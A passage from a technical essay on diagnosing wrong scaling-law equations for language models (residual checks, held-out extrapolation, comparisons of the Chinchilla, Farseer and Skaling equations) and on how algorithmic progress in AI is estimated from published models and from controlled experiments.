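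The best allocation is less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues state that the fit with the five runs implies 25.6 tokens per parameter, but the fitted values they print give about 6 at Chinchilla's compute. The loss changes slowly near its minimum. If the fit with the five runs were correct, training Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens would give a loss only about 0.003 above the minimum. A developer can therefore tolerate some error in the exponent a, though 12% of a very large budget is still a lot of money. The exponent is much less reliable if the runs cover only one side of the optimum or include only a few models.

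Individual parameters such as B, β and E are the least reliable, and theorists trying to explain the value of β should be cautious about using any single fit. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss are also unreliable. In the table, including or excluding five runs changes that compute by a factor of about four. Most of the predicted loss at this scale is irreducible, so raising E from 1.82 to 1.89 means that the reducible part must shrink to 0.11, rather than 0.18, for the loss to reach 2.0. Under the fit that includes the five runs, no compute budget can reach a loss of 1.85, while under the other fit a large enough budget can.

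## How to detect that the equation is wrong

Suppose the true loss follows L = 2 + 8/√x, where x is the scale of a run. Five noiseless runs at x = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 have losses of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. An analyst who doesn't know that the loss can't fall below 2 fits a pure power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The fit looks good, with an R² of about 0.97, but at x = 4,096 it predicts an impossible loss of 1.12, while the true loss is 2.125.

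More runs over the same range would not help. With hundreds of models spaced evenly in log x between 1 and 256, the line would have the same slope and much narrower error bars, but its forecast, 1.08, would be slightly worse. There is also no faulty run to remove, since all five losses are exact.

The five losses do contain evidence of the error. Several methods can find it, and each misses some kinds of misfit.

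### Patterns in the residuals

A residual is the gap between an observed loss and the fitted one.

| x | Loss | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.95 | +12% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.33 | −5% |
| 16 | 4 | 4.48 | −11% |
| 64 | 3 | 3.17 | −5% |
| 256 | 2.5 | 2.24 | +12% |

The residuals' signs run plus, minus, minus, minus, plus because a straight line has been fitted to data that bend. The bend also shows in the slopes. For each fourfold increase in x, log₂ L changes by −0.66 over the first three runs and by −0.34 over the last three, whereas a power law would have the same slope throughout. R² is barely affected because it compares the residuals with the total spread of the losses, which is large over a wide range of scales.

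With only five runs, noise alone could easily produce this order of signs. The size of the residuals is better evidence. They reach 12%, while Choshen and colleagues cite at most 3.5% variation between restarts of the same model.

A language-model scaling law has two inputs, model size and training tokens, so an analyst should plot the residuals against each input and against their ratio. The analyst should also compare the residuals across compute budgets, for which there are two standard tests. The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all the residuals and checks whether some budgets have too many high or low ranks, which would mean that the curve is too low or too high there. Levene's test compares the spread of the residuals between budgets.

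Czech and colleagues examined residuals in six sets of IsoFLOP runs and, in most sets, found no strong evidence that the spread differed by budget. This supports giving every budget the same weight in a fit, but it is weak evidence that the equation is right. If the fitted surface is too high in the middle of every IsoFLOP curve and too low at both ends, the errors can cancel within each budget and have the same spread in all of them. Comparing the mean or the spread of the residuals across budgets would then not reveal the problem.

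The position of outliers can also help show that the equation is wrong. All 28 runs that Czech and colleagues flagged for lying far from a smooth curve through their neighbors were at the end of an IsoFLOP curve, with no unflagged run beyond them. Random faults would fall all along the curves. Some of these runs may have nothing wrong with them, because a curve through the neighbors has to extrapolate at the ends. But a wrong equation also usually errs most at the ends, so a filter like this can remove the best evidence that the equation is wrong.

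Robust fitting can hide misfit in the same way. If the analyst in the example uses the Huber loss with δ = 0.001, the line passes almost exactly through the runs at x = 4 and x = 64, while both end runs lie about 18% above it and look like outliers. The fit looks cleaner, but the forecast at x = 4,096 is worse. If the analyst then drops the end runs, the other three lie within 4% of a new line and R² rises to 0.99, but the forecast worsens again, falling to 1.04.

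A quick check is to fit the same runs with and without a robust loss. On 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues obtained E = 1.905 and β = 0.459 with squared error, and E = 1.827 and β = 0.408 with a Huber loss. These differences are about one to two times the standard errors that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, which is large for two fits to identical data. The comparison shows that some runs strongly affect the fit, but not whether the problem is in those runs or in the equation.

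### Refitting on part of the range

If the equation is right, fits to different parts of the range should agree apart from noise. In the example they do not.

| Runs in the fit | Change in log₂ L per fourfold x | Forecast at x = 4,096 (truth 2.125) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 to 16 | −0.66 | 0.63 |
| x = 1 to 64 | −0.58 | 0.85 |
| x = 1 to 256 | −0.50 | 1.12 |
| x = 4 to 256 | −0.42 | 1.32 |
| x = 16 to 256 | −0.34 | 1.54 |

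As the analyst drops small runs and adds large ones, the slope steadily flattens and the forecast rises. An analyst who saw this trend should expect the next run to lie above the line. Dropping the small runs makes the forecast more accurate, which is an argument for a curated fit when the equation is wrong, but even the best of these forecasts is 28% too low.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran this kind of check on part of a collection of about 1,000 models from the Chinese developer StepFun. They added larger and larger models to the fit and each time predicted the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model. The Chinchilla equation's error stayed high throughout, while the error of their own equation, Farseer, fell clearly. In a similar test on 6.4-billion-parameter models, Farseer's error was 0.60% when the fit stopped at 1.9 billion parameters and 0.06% when it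 stopped at 5.4 billion. Part of that fall comes from extrapolating less far. An error that remains as the fitted models approach the target's size is stronger evidence about the equation, because a lack of data can't easily explain it.

Removing one run at a time shows whether a single run is responsible for the error. In the example, the forecast is 1.32 without the run at x = 1, 0.85 without the run at x = 256, and between 1.10 and 1.17 when any one of the middle three is removed. All five forecasts are far below 2, so no single run can be responsible. If one faulty run were the cause, removing it would make the pattern in the other residuals disappear.

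Influence alone doesn't make a run suspect, since the runs at the ends of the range have the most influence on any slope. Removing runs one at a time can also miss a group of faulty runs. If several runs share a fault, as the five Chinchilla outliers perhaps do, removing one barely changes the curve because the others still affect the fit in the same way.

### Testing a richer equation

The pure power law is a special case of an equation with a floor, L = E + A/x^α, in which E is zero. Statisticians call such equations nested, and a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. The richer equation always fits at least as well, so the test measures whether it fits better by more than chance would allow. If each log loss has independent, normally distributed noise of known size σ, the test statistic is

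(S₀ − S₁)/σ²,

where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared residuals under the simple and the richer equation. For one extra parameter, the usual threshold is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. (When the simple equation sits at the edge of the allowed range, as with a floor that can't be negative, the proper threshold is lower, at 2.71.)

In the example, S₀ is 0.043 in natural logarithms and S₁ is zero. If the runs had 1% noise, the misfit would contribute 429 to the statistic, and the test would decisively reject the power law. With 10% noise it would contribute only 4.3, and the test would often miss the floor. A test on noisy published runs can therefore miss an error in the equation that a test on a smaller, cleaner suite would detect. More runs make the error easier to detect, though they don't improve the forecast. Twenty runs at each of the five scales would raise the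 4.3 to 86.

The test treats every point as independent, so including many checkpoints from one run inflates the statistic. It can also reject an equation only in favor of the rival the analyst proposed. Any equation that bends, even one with no floor, would beat a straight line here, so a decisive result against the power law would not show that the floor exists.

### Predicting runs left out of the fit

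Held-out extrapolation tests the forecast directly. A line fitted to the first four runs predicts a loss of 1.90 for the fifth, but the true loss is 2.5. This 24% error, at only four times the scale of the fit, is far too large to be noise. The test needs no rival equation and no assumption about the noise.

The analyst must hold out the largest runs from the fit, not a random selection. A random selection mostly tests whether the curve can fill gaps between known points, which a wrong equation often does well. Even with the largest runs held out, the test can't detect a change in the trend that begins beyond them. The largest runs are also expensive and therefore few, so one badly tuned model can make a good equation fail the test. If an analyst tries twenty equations and keeps the one that best predicts the held-out runs, those runs have in effect become part of the fit.

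### Equations that let size and data interact

The Chinchilla equation already has a floor, so a missing floor can't be the cause of a misfit. The slope may instead change with scale. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed smoothly broken power laws, which join several power laws with gradual bends. Each bend adds three parameters, for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope.

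More recent work questions a different assumption, that extra training data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. The Chinchilla equation implies this because it adds a size penalty to a data penalty. Four runs are enough to test it, with a small and a large model each trained on both a small and a large dataset.

Suppose the true loss is 1 plus the square root of the sum of a size penalty and a data penalty. The size penalty is 9 for the small model and 2 for the large one, and the data penalty is 16 for the small dataset and 7 for the large one. Switching to the large dataset lowers the small model's loss from 6 to 5, a drop of 1, and the large model's from 5.24 to 4, a drop of 1.24. The best fit that adds separate size and data terms predicts a loss 0.06 too high when model and dataset are both small or both large, and 0.06 too low when one is small and the other large.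 Over a full grid of runs, residuals like these form a saddle.

The StepFun team looked for this interaction by subtracting the losses of neighboring runs. The difference L(N, D) − L(N, √2·D) cancels everything that depends only on model size. Under an additive law, it would be the same for every model size at a given D. In the StepFun data it varied systematically with N. The team therefore let both the size of the data penalty and its exponent depend on N:

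L = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) · D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁)).

The Farseer equation has nine parameters. With their published values, its data exponent falls from about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters to 0.31 at 1 billion and 0.21 at 6.4 billion. The Chinchilla equation uses one exponent for all three sizes, and it predicted best for models in the middle of the fitted range.

Farseer's average error on test runs outside the fitted grid, including the 25.1-billion-parameter model, was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla equation. The team calls this a 433% reduction, but relative to the Chinchilla error it is 81%. The team trained on web text, mathematics and code, and measured loss in bits per character on a separate set of web pages, books and papers.

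However, the equation's first term falls towards zero as models grow, which is odd. With the published values, that term is 0.35 for a 6.4-billion-parameter model and would be about 0.10 for a trillion-parameter model. The equation may be accurate within a few times the tested scales and still fail far beyond them, as the straight line does in the example.

### One extra parameter

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed a simpler way to include the interaction. The team, at Meta, raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

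L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. With k below 1, larger models gain more from extra data, as in the square-root example, where k is one half. Other researchers had used this form in 2025, but according to Videau and colleagues, they had not published a controlled comparison with the additive form.

The team first estimated the interaction between N and D without assuming any scaling law. It fitted small polynomial surfaces to neighboring runs and used them to estimate the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which is zero for every additive equation. The estimates were non-zero throughout the StepFun grid and mostly negative. Their mostly negative sign is stronger evidence of an interaction than their being non-zero, because noise alone would make almost any estimate non-zero.

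The team then tested all three equations on two grids of runs. One has 404 StepFun runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and the other has 134 of the team's own runs with up to 4.9 billion. For each grid, the team held out the largest models, the longest runs, and a few runs far larger in scale than the grid. The table gives the average percentage error on each held-out set.

| Equation | StepFun: larger models | StepFun: more data | StepFun: far beyond | Meta: larger models | Meta: more data | Meta: far beyond |
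|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Farseer | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Skaling | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The Chinchilla equation had an R² above 0.99 on randomly held-out runs within both grids, so an analyst who relied on R² would have missed the 5.17% error. Skaling was much better than the other two equations in five of the six tests. In the sixth, on runs far beyond the StepFun grid, it was hardly better, so none of the three equations fully describes that surface. The tests far beyond the grids are also small, with seven runs for StepFun and three for Meta.

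Farseer did far worse in Videau and colleagues' test than in its own team's. They tried several fitting methods, including StepFun's, and none gave a substantially better fit. Their test was probably harder, because they withheld 102 of the 404 grid runs, including all the largest models. Farseer's errors also varied widely depending on which runs were left out of the fit. Its nine parameters may be able to describe the surface but be too many to estimate reliably.

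The choice of equation also affects how many runs a fit needs. Videau and colleagues refitted the equations to an L-shaped subset made up of the smallest models trained on many amounts of data and models of many sizes trained on the smallest amounts. On the StepFun grid, this subset used about a tenth of the full grid's compute. Fitting to the subset instead of all the runs raised the Chinchilla equation's error in predicting runs far beyond the grid from 2.46% to 9.82% on the StepFun grid and from 5.17% to 14.63% on Meta's. Skaling's errors with the subset were 1.51% and 1.15%. The subset works well for Skaling but is a poor choice for the Chinchilla equation, which is additive and so least accurate on the unbalanced runs that the subset consists of. On the StepFun grid, Skaling predicted the distant runs better from the subset than from all the runs, although the difference is within the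 variation between fits.

Another test compares pooled and separate fits. Videau and colleagues sorted StepFun runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and predicted them.

| Fit | Average error on the 112 held-out runs |
|---|---|
| Separate power law with a floor for each group | 0.99% |
| Chinchilla, all groups pooled | 2.34% |
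| Farseer, all groups pooled | 0.80% |
| Skaling, all groups pooled | 0.60% |

With the additive equation, pooling the groups did more than twice as badly as fitting each one separately, but with a better equation, pooling did better than the separate fits. All these runs came from one developer, so the difference can't come from mixing recipes. An analyst whose pooled fit predicts poorly should therefore check the equation before concluding that the runs don't belong together.

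The interaction may not be universal. k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on both of the main grids, but 0.77 to 0.90 on a StepFun grid of models evaluated on code and 0.77 on 245 recovered Chinchilla runs. Skaling's advantage was smaller on the code runs, and the two equations did about equally well on the Chinchilla runs. Videau and colleagues suggest that tuning partly explains the differences, because how a team sets learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent interaction, and therefore k.

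Equations that predict loss more accurately also haven't settled how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. On the StepFun runs, Skaling implies that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, and two estimates made without a scaling law show the same trend. At 2×10^25 FLOPs, all three give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla equation fitted to the same runs gives about 380. But StepFun's team concluded from Farseer that the ratio should rise with compute, and Skaling also implies a rising ratio on Meta's grid. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a ratio from one equation just because it predicts held-out losses well.

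### Curves that fit equally well

An equation can also give unreliable forecasts because too many versions of it fit the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied this with a method that finds every version that fits nearly as well as the best one. The usual search from a grid of starting points can't show whether a better fit exists elsewhere or how many different curves fit almost as well.

Their method, called branch and bound, divides the possible parameter values into boxes and eliminates whole boxes at a time. They first rewrite the scaling law so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss of every run in the fit. The lowest and highest corners of a box then give the lowest and highest losses that any curve in the box can predict for each run. In the floor example, if E is at most 1 in a box and the penalty at x = 1 is at most 5, no curve in the box can predict more than 6 for the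 first run. That run's loss is 10, so every curve in the box has an error of at least 4 on it.

Adding up the unavoidable errors over all runs gives a lower limit on the total error in the box. If this limit is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. The search stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A second version looks for the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves within that tolerance of the best fit.

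In one synthetic example, ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs have 2% noise. Two curves whose compute estimates differ by a factor of 74.6 have fitting errors that differ by less than 0.12%. Across all curves within 1% of the best fit, the predicted loss at 3×10^23 FLOPs ranges from 0.12 to 0.24.

The true loss at that scale is about 0.045, well below the whole range. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the data from a broken power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at 1.7×10^18 FLOPs, then fitted a single power law with a floor. The single power law can match the gentler slope only as the approach to a floor, so it predicts too high a loss. The straight line in the earlier example makes the opposite mistake. The guarantee therefore covers every near-best version of the chosen equation, but does not hold if the equation is wrong.

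The 14- to 146-fold differences on real data came from four sets of runs: Chinchilla, Llama 3, Delphi and a 149-run suite from Apple. The guaranteed search was impractical for these five-parameter fits, so the team used an ordinary local search to find the extreme curves, and the true ranges could be wider. But if the standard fits were better, fewer curves would match them and the ranges would be narrower.

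Ambiguous data and a wrong equation need different remedies. When the data are ambiguous, several curves fit well and leave random-looking residuals, but their forecasts diverge. More runs can help if they are placed where the curves disagree. When the equation is wrong, no choice of parameters removes the pattern in the residuals, and more runs narrow the range around a wrong forecast. With hundreds of noiseless runs in the floor example, the near-best straight lines would all predict almost exactly 1.08.

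Changing the equation to fix a poor fit can also make its parameters harder to determine. When Videau and colleagues added the parameter k to the equation for the StepFun grid, the estimated floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. They don't conclude that the floor is nearly zero, because a low k makes the loss fall more slowly at large scales, much as a higher floor does, and none of their runs are large enough to tell the two apart.

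### Deciding whether the run or the equation is at fault

Suppose the analyst fits a line to the runs from x = 1 to 64, then trains the model at x = 256. The line predicts a loss of 1.90, but the actual loss is 2.5, which is 32% higher. The run could be faulty, or the curve could be flattening. The analyst can check these possibilities with the methods above, starting with those that take the least work.

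1. Check the records for a crash, a wrong learning rate, a miscounted model size or a misread figure, and correct or drop the run if there is one. The same rule must apply to runs that fit the curve well.

2. Make sure that the search found the best fit. Once α and β are fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B under squared error, so an analyst can search over two numbers instead of five. In one of Czech and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions of the search from about 3.5×10^11 to 11. The shortcut doesn't work directly for the usual Huber loss on log losses, but it gives a good starting point.

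3. Remove the run and refit. If the other residuals then look random, the run may be faulty. If they still bend, the equation is the better suspect. In the example, the line through the first four runs leaves residuals of plus, minus, minus, plus, so it was already bending away from the data before the fifth run.

4. Look at the run's neighbors in size, data and tokens per parameter. Several odd runs in the same corner, all off in the same direction, are unlikely to be separate accidents. They point to the equation or to a fault that they share.

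5. Repeat the run with a different random seed, then train a new model at a nearby scale. At x = 128, the line through the first four runs predicts 2.32, while the true curve gives 2.71. A result near 2.71 would confirm that the curve is flattening, and it costs about half as much as repeating the run at x = 256 if cost grows in proportion to x.

6. Change the training practice at the scale in question, for instance by tuning the learning rate again. If the loss returns to the curve, the recipe was at fault. No test on the original runs can replace this step, because a tuning error that grows with scale bends the curve just as a wrong equation does. Kaplan's small models had errors of this kind.

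7. If the run still stands, try a richer equation and judge it by its predictions for larger runs that played no part in choosing it.

Someone working with published runs usually can't take the fifth and sixth steps, so the cause may remain unknown. They can still publish the forecast with and without the run, and under both equations. In the example, the forecast at x = 4,096 is 0.85 without the run at x = 256 and 1.12 with it. An equation with a floor, fitted to all five runs, gives 2.125. The choice of equation affects the forecast more here than the disputed run does.

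## Algorithmic progress estimated from published results and from experiments

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a given loss took 10^22 FLOPs last year and takes 2.5×10^21 today, progress was 4× a year, and the required compute halved every six months. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms, because both reduce the compute needed.

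Forecasters combine this rate with the growth of compute to estimate how capable future models will be. The rate also determines how soon other developers can afford a capability that only the richest can afford now. If a model takes 10^25 FLOPs to train today, an equally capable one will take 10^23 in about four years at 3× a year, or in little more than one year at 60×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the rate is an input to models of what happens once AI systems automate AI research.

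Nobody can observe the rate of algorithmic progress directly, so analysts infer it from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore also changes the estimate of progress.

### A scaling law with a time term

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a pooled fit. They collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, each scored on one of three standard texts (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank). About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the loss, date, parameter count and training dataset size that the equation needs. The main analysis kept at most three models from any one paper.

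The team started from the Chinchilla equation and replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

L = A/(N·e^(pt))^α + B/(D·e^(qt))^β

Here t is the publication date in years, and p and q are the yearly rates at which developers learned to make better use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the required compute halves every ln 2/(p + q) years. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss, which the data were insufficient to estimate precisely.

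Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications, combining 15 equations with six strengths of a penalty against large parameters. They tested each specification by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the others. In the equation they chose, each of the three texts has its own A and B, but all share the same exponents and rates of progress. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The ten best specifications together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

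The best equations without a time term had a prediction error about 30% higher than the chosen equation's. This is good evidence that models improved for reasons other than size and data, but it doesn't establish how fast. Like any random hold-out, leaving out one model at a time mostly tests interpolation, and equations with quite different rates of improvement can interpolate about equally well.

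The estimate also changed with the choice of models. In one check, the team counted every token a model saw in training, including repeats, instead of the size of its dataset. About 90 models had no record of how often they repeated their data. Dropping these models gave a halving time of 3.5 months (10.8× per year), while keeping them and assuming a single pass gave 9.1 months (2.5× per year). The intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be chance, but reporting only one estimate would have given readers a very different impression depending on which was chosen.

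### Why scale and date are hard to separate

Developers published better methods and larger models at the same time. Suppose a model's score follows

score = a + b·log₁₀ C + g·t,

so that b is the number of points gained from ten times more compute and g is the number gained each year from better methods. If compute grows by exactly h factors of ten a year, the score rises by s = bh + g points a year. The data reveal s and h, but any b with a matching g fits them equally well. Algorithmic progress, in factors of ten a year, is g/b, or s/b − h.

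For example, let compute grow 4× a year (h = 0.6) and let the best scores rise by 6 points a year.

| Assumed gain from 10× compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.4× a year |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4× a year |
| 2.5 points | 1.5 | 4.5 | 63× a year |

Only models that depart from the trend, such as small models published late, can show which row is right. But these models may not be typical of their time. A small late model could come from a university group with an unusual method or outdated habits. In the earlier two-family example, the pooled line overstated the effect of compute because it included gains from a newer recipe. Here the error can overstate or understate that effect.

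Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of the equations they rejected illustrates it. That equation used total compute in place of separate terms for model size and data. Its fitted exponent on compute was 0.004, which meant that compute had almost no effect on loss and the date accounted for nearly all the improvement. The resulting halving time was one to five months. They rejected the equation partly because its prediction error was about 15 times that of the one they chose.

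Differences between developers can bias the estimate even when dates and sizes vary enough. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the time term assumes every developer has the same methods in a given year, when in fact some are ahead. A developer that knows its methods are good will consider this when choosing how much compute and data to use. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit overstates the effect of data and understates progress. If good methods lead developers to use less data, the fit overstates progress.

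Whitfill simulated this with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, and set the true rate at 45% a year. The pooled fit gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, and nobody knows how much they actually do.

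Whitfill also compares the pooled data exponent, about 0.04, with the 0.37 from controlled runs. Since progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, the pooled rate could be about nine times too high. He calls this comparison a first pass, and it probably exaggerates the problem. The pooled equation has no irreducible loss, so its exponents describe how the whole loss falls, while 0.37 applies only to the part that more data can remove. In the refitted Chinchilla law, that part is about a sixth of the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, so 1% more data lowers the whole loss by about 0.06%. When Ho and colleagues added an irreducible loss, their exponents hardly changed, but the fit also put that loss at about zero for WikiText, so this check is inconclusive. Even so, a member of their team, writing for Epoch AI, has since called Whitfill's objection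 "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Testing the innovations themselves

An experiment can avoid this bias by training old and new methods at the same compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for several well-known innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and reverted one component at a time to an older version. The components were the activation function, the encoding of word positions, the normalization of signals between layers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

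Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the savings overlapped and the combined gain was only 7.9×. Including published estimates for improvements the team did not test (better data, better tokenizers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76×. Ho and colleagues' rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies 22,000×.

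The team then looked for gains that grow with scale. It trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A Transformer without the newer components had nearly the same scaling exponent as the modern one, so those components seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every scale.

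A gain that grows with compute follows directly from a difference in exponents. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−u) for the old method and as C^(−v) for the new one, the saving is proportional to

C^(1 − u/v).

The team reports an exponent of v = 0.093 for its Transformers. With an LSTM exponent of 0.060, the saving grows about 2.3-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1× a year, as it did for notable models, the measured saving rises by about 65% a year even without new algorithms.

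Extending their fitted curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, the compute of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of about 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | How the team obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | Extrapolated from small runs |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7× | Calculated from scaling laws |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | Small-scale tests and a published estimate for mixture of experts |

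The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The second assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

The team reports a remaining gap of 6.5× between its total and the pooled estimate of 22,000×, but its total covers 2012 to 2023, while the pooled estimate starts in 2014. At a halving time of 8.4 months, the pooled estimate for the longer period would be about 54,000×, and the gap would be about 16×. Better data, better tokenizers and innovations the team did not test could explain the gap, or the pooled rate could be too high.

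The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates compute by a factor of about 100,000. Over that range, the saving in the example above grows 59-fold with an LSTM exponent of 0.060 but only 32-fold with 0.065. Poor tuning of the larger LSTMs could easily shift the exponent by this much, much as poor tuning of small models inflated Kaplan's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

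Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the paper in which the gain exceeded 20,000× at 10^23 FLOPs, or 2.23× a year. The current version, which cites work from September 2026, gives 3,360× at a lower compute level, or 2.1× a year. The total fell by a factor of six, but the yearly rate hardly changed, because spreading a gain over 11 years greatly reduces the effect of any error in the total.

### What each design can measure

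The pooled fit covers everything that changed in published models, including data and small tricks that nobody has tested separately, so it can't reliably isolate the effect of any one change. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a saving of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale, while Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% to it. Ho and colleagues tried giving Transformers their own exponents, but this didn't improve the predictions. Developers rarely trained LSTMs at large scale, so published results provide little evidence of how they would compare with Transformers there.

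Experiments can identify the effect of a particular change at the scales tested. They can't measure innovations that developers keep secret, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. It cites the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it applies better to a developer who can copy an existing model than to one trying to build the first.

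The two designs also measure different things if gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they always need half as much compute as ordinary Transformers, so progress relative to Transformers is zero. A yearly rate therefore means little unless the analyst names the older method used for comparison and the amount of compute.

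The scale dependence of algorithmic gains matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that algorithmic progress should not be modeled as a single efficiency multiplier, because past gains were larger at larger scales. In its extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, so automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms without a matching jump in capabilities. The paper considers the evidence against the single multiplier conclusive, which is too strong for a result that relies heavily on extrapolated LSTM runs. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a rate of progress measured while compute was growing 4× a year would continue if compute stopped growing.

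### Catching up with earlier models

A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and see how little compute later models needed to reach it. This measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can reduce the compute needed to reproduce a capability once someone has achieved it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on the output of existing models.

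*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. It took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely".

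The author set thresholds every 5 points, from 5 to 65. At each threshold, a model counted if it reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. The author fitted a line to the logarithm of these record-setters' compute against release date, which gave a yearly rate for that threshold. The author then weighted the thresholds subjectively, giving zero weight to those from 50 upwards, which had at most two record-setters each. The weighted average was 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title. The unweighted median was 16×.

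Two of the nine weighted thresholds have steep lines that account for most of the difference between the headline and the median. At the threshold of 45, the estimate was about 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. At 25, it was 210× a year. Leaving out the 45 threshold and keeping the other weights would lower the average from 57× to about 25×, and leaving out both would lower it to 17×.

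The author tested individual models by removing each record-setter in turn, finding the new record-setters and refitting the line.

| Threshold | Rate with all models | Lowest and highest rate with one model removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 20 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 40 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |

At every weighted threshold except 10, which had only three record-setters, the rate stayed near or above 8× a year. The author concluded that single outliers don't explain the fast progress. This seems right, but the upper ends of the ranges show how unreliable the individual lines are. The test also can't detect an error that many of the models share.

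A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected in the comments that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The reader argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them. The author reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell to about 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the objection was wrong, but still considered the drop in the average large for two data points and preferred the median.

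The author had acknowledged in the post that Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially those of older models, as estimates awaiting independent evaluation, and that its method for obtaining them is unclear. Another reader objected that this deserved more attention, because the early parts of the trend lines rest on scores of unknown origin. If these scores are too low, progress looks faster than it was. The author agreed that this could be significant but replied that the scores seemed reasonable. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, gave a median of about 17× and a weighted average of about 71×. This answers that objection well, since removing the doubtful period did not slow the trend.

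Selecting record-setters creates a further bias. Suppose ten equally efficient models have compute estimates that are typically off by a factor of two. The lowest estimate will on average be about three times too low, so the record appears to fall threefold even though efficiency hasn't improved. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200× a year, until the author corrected errors in the database's compute estimates for a couple of models.

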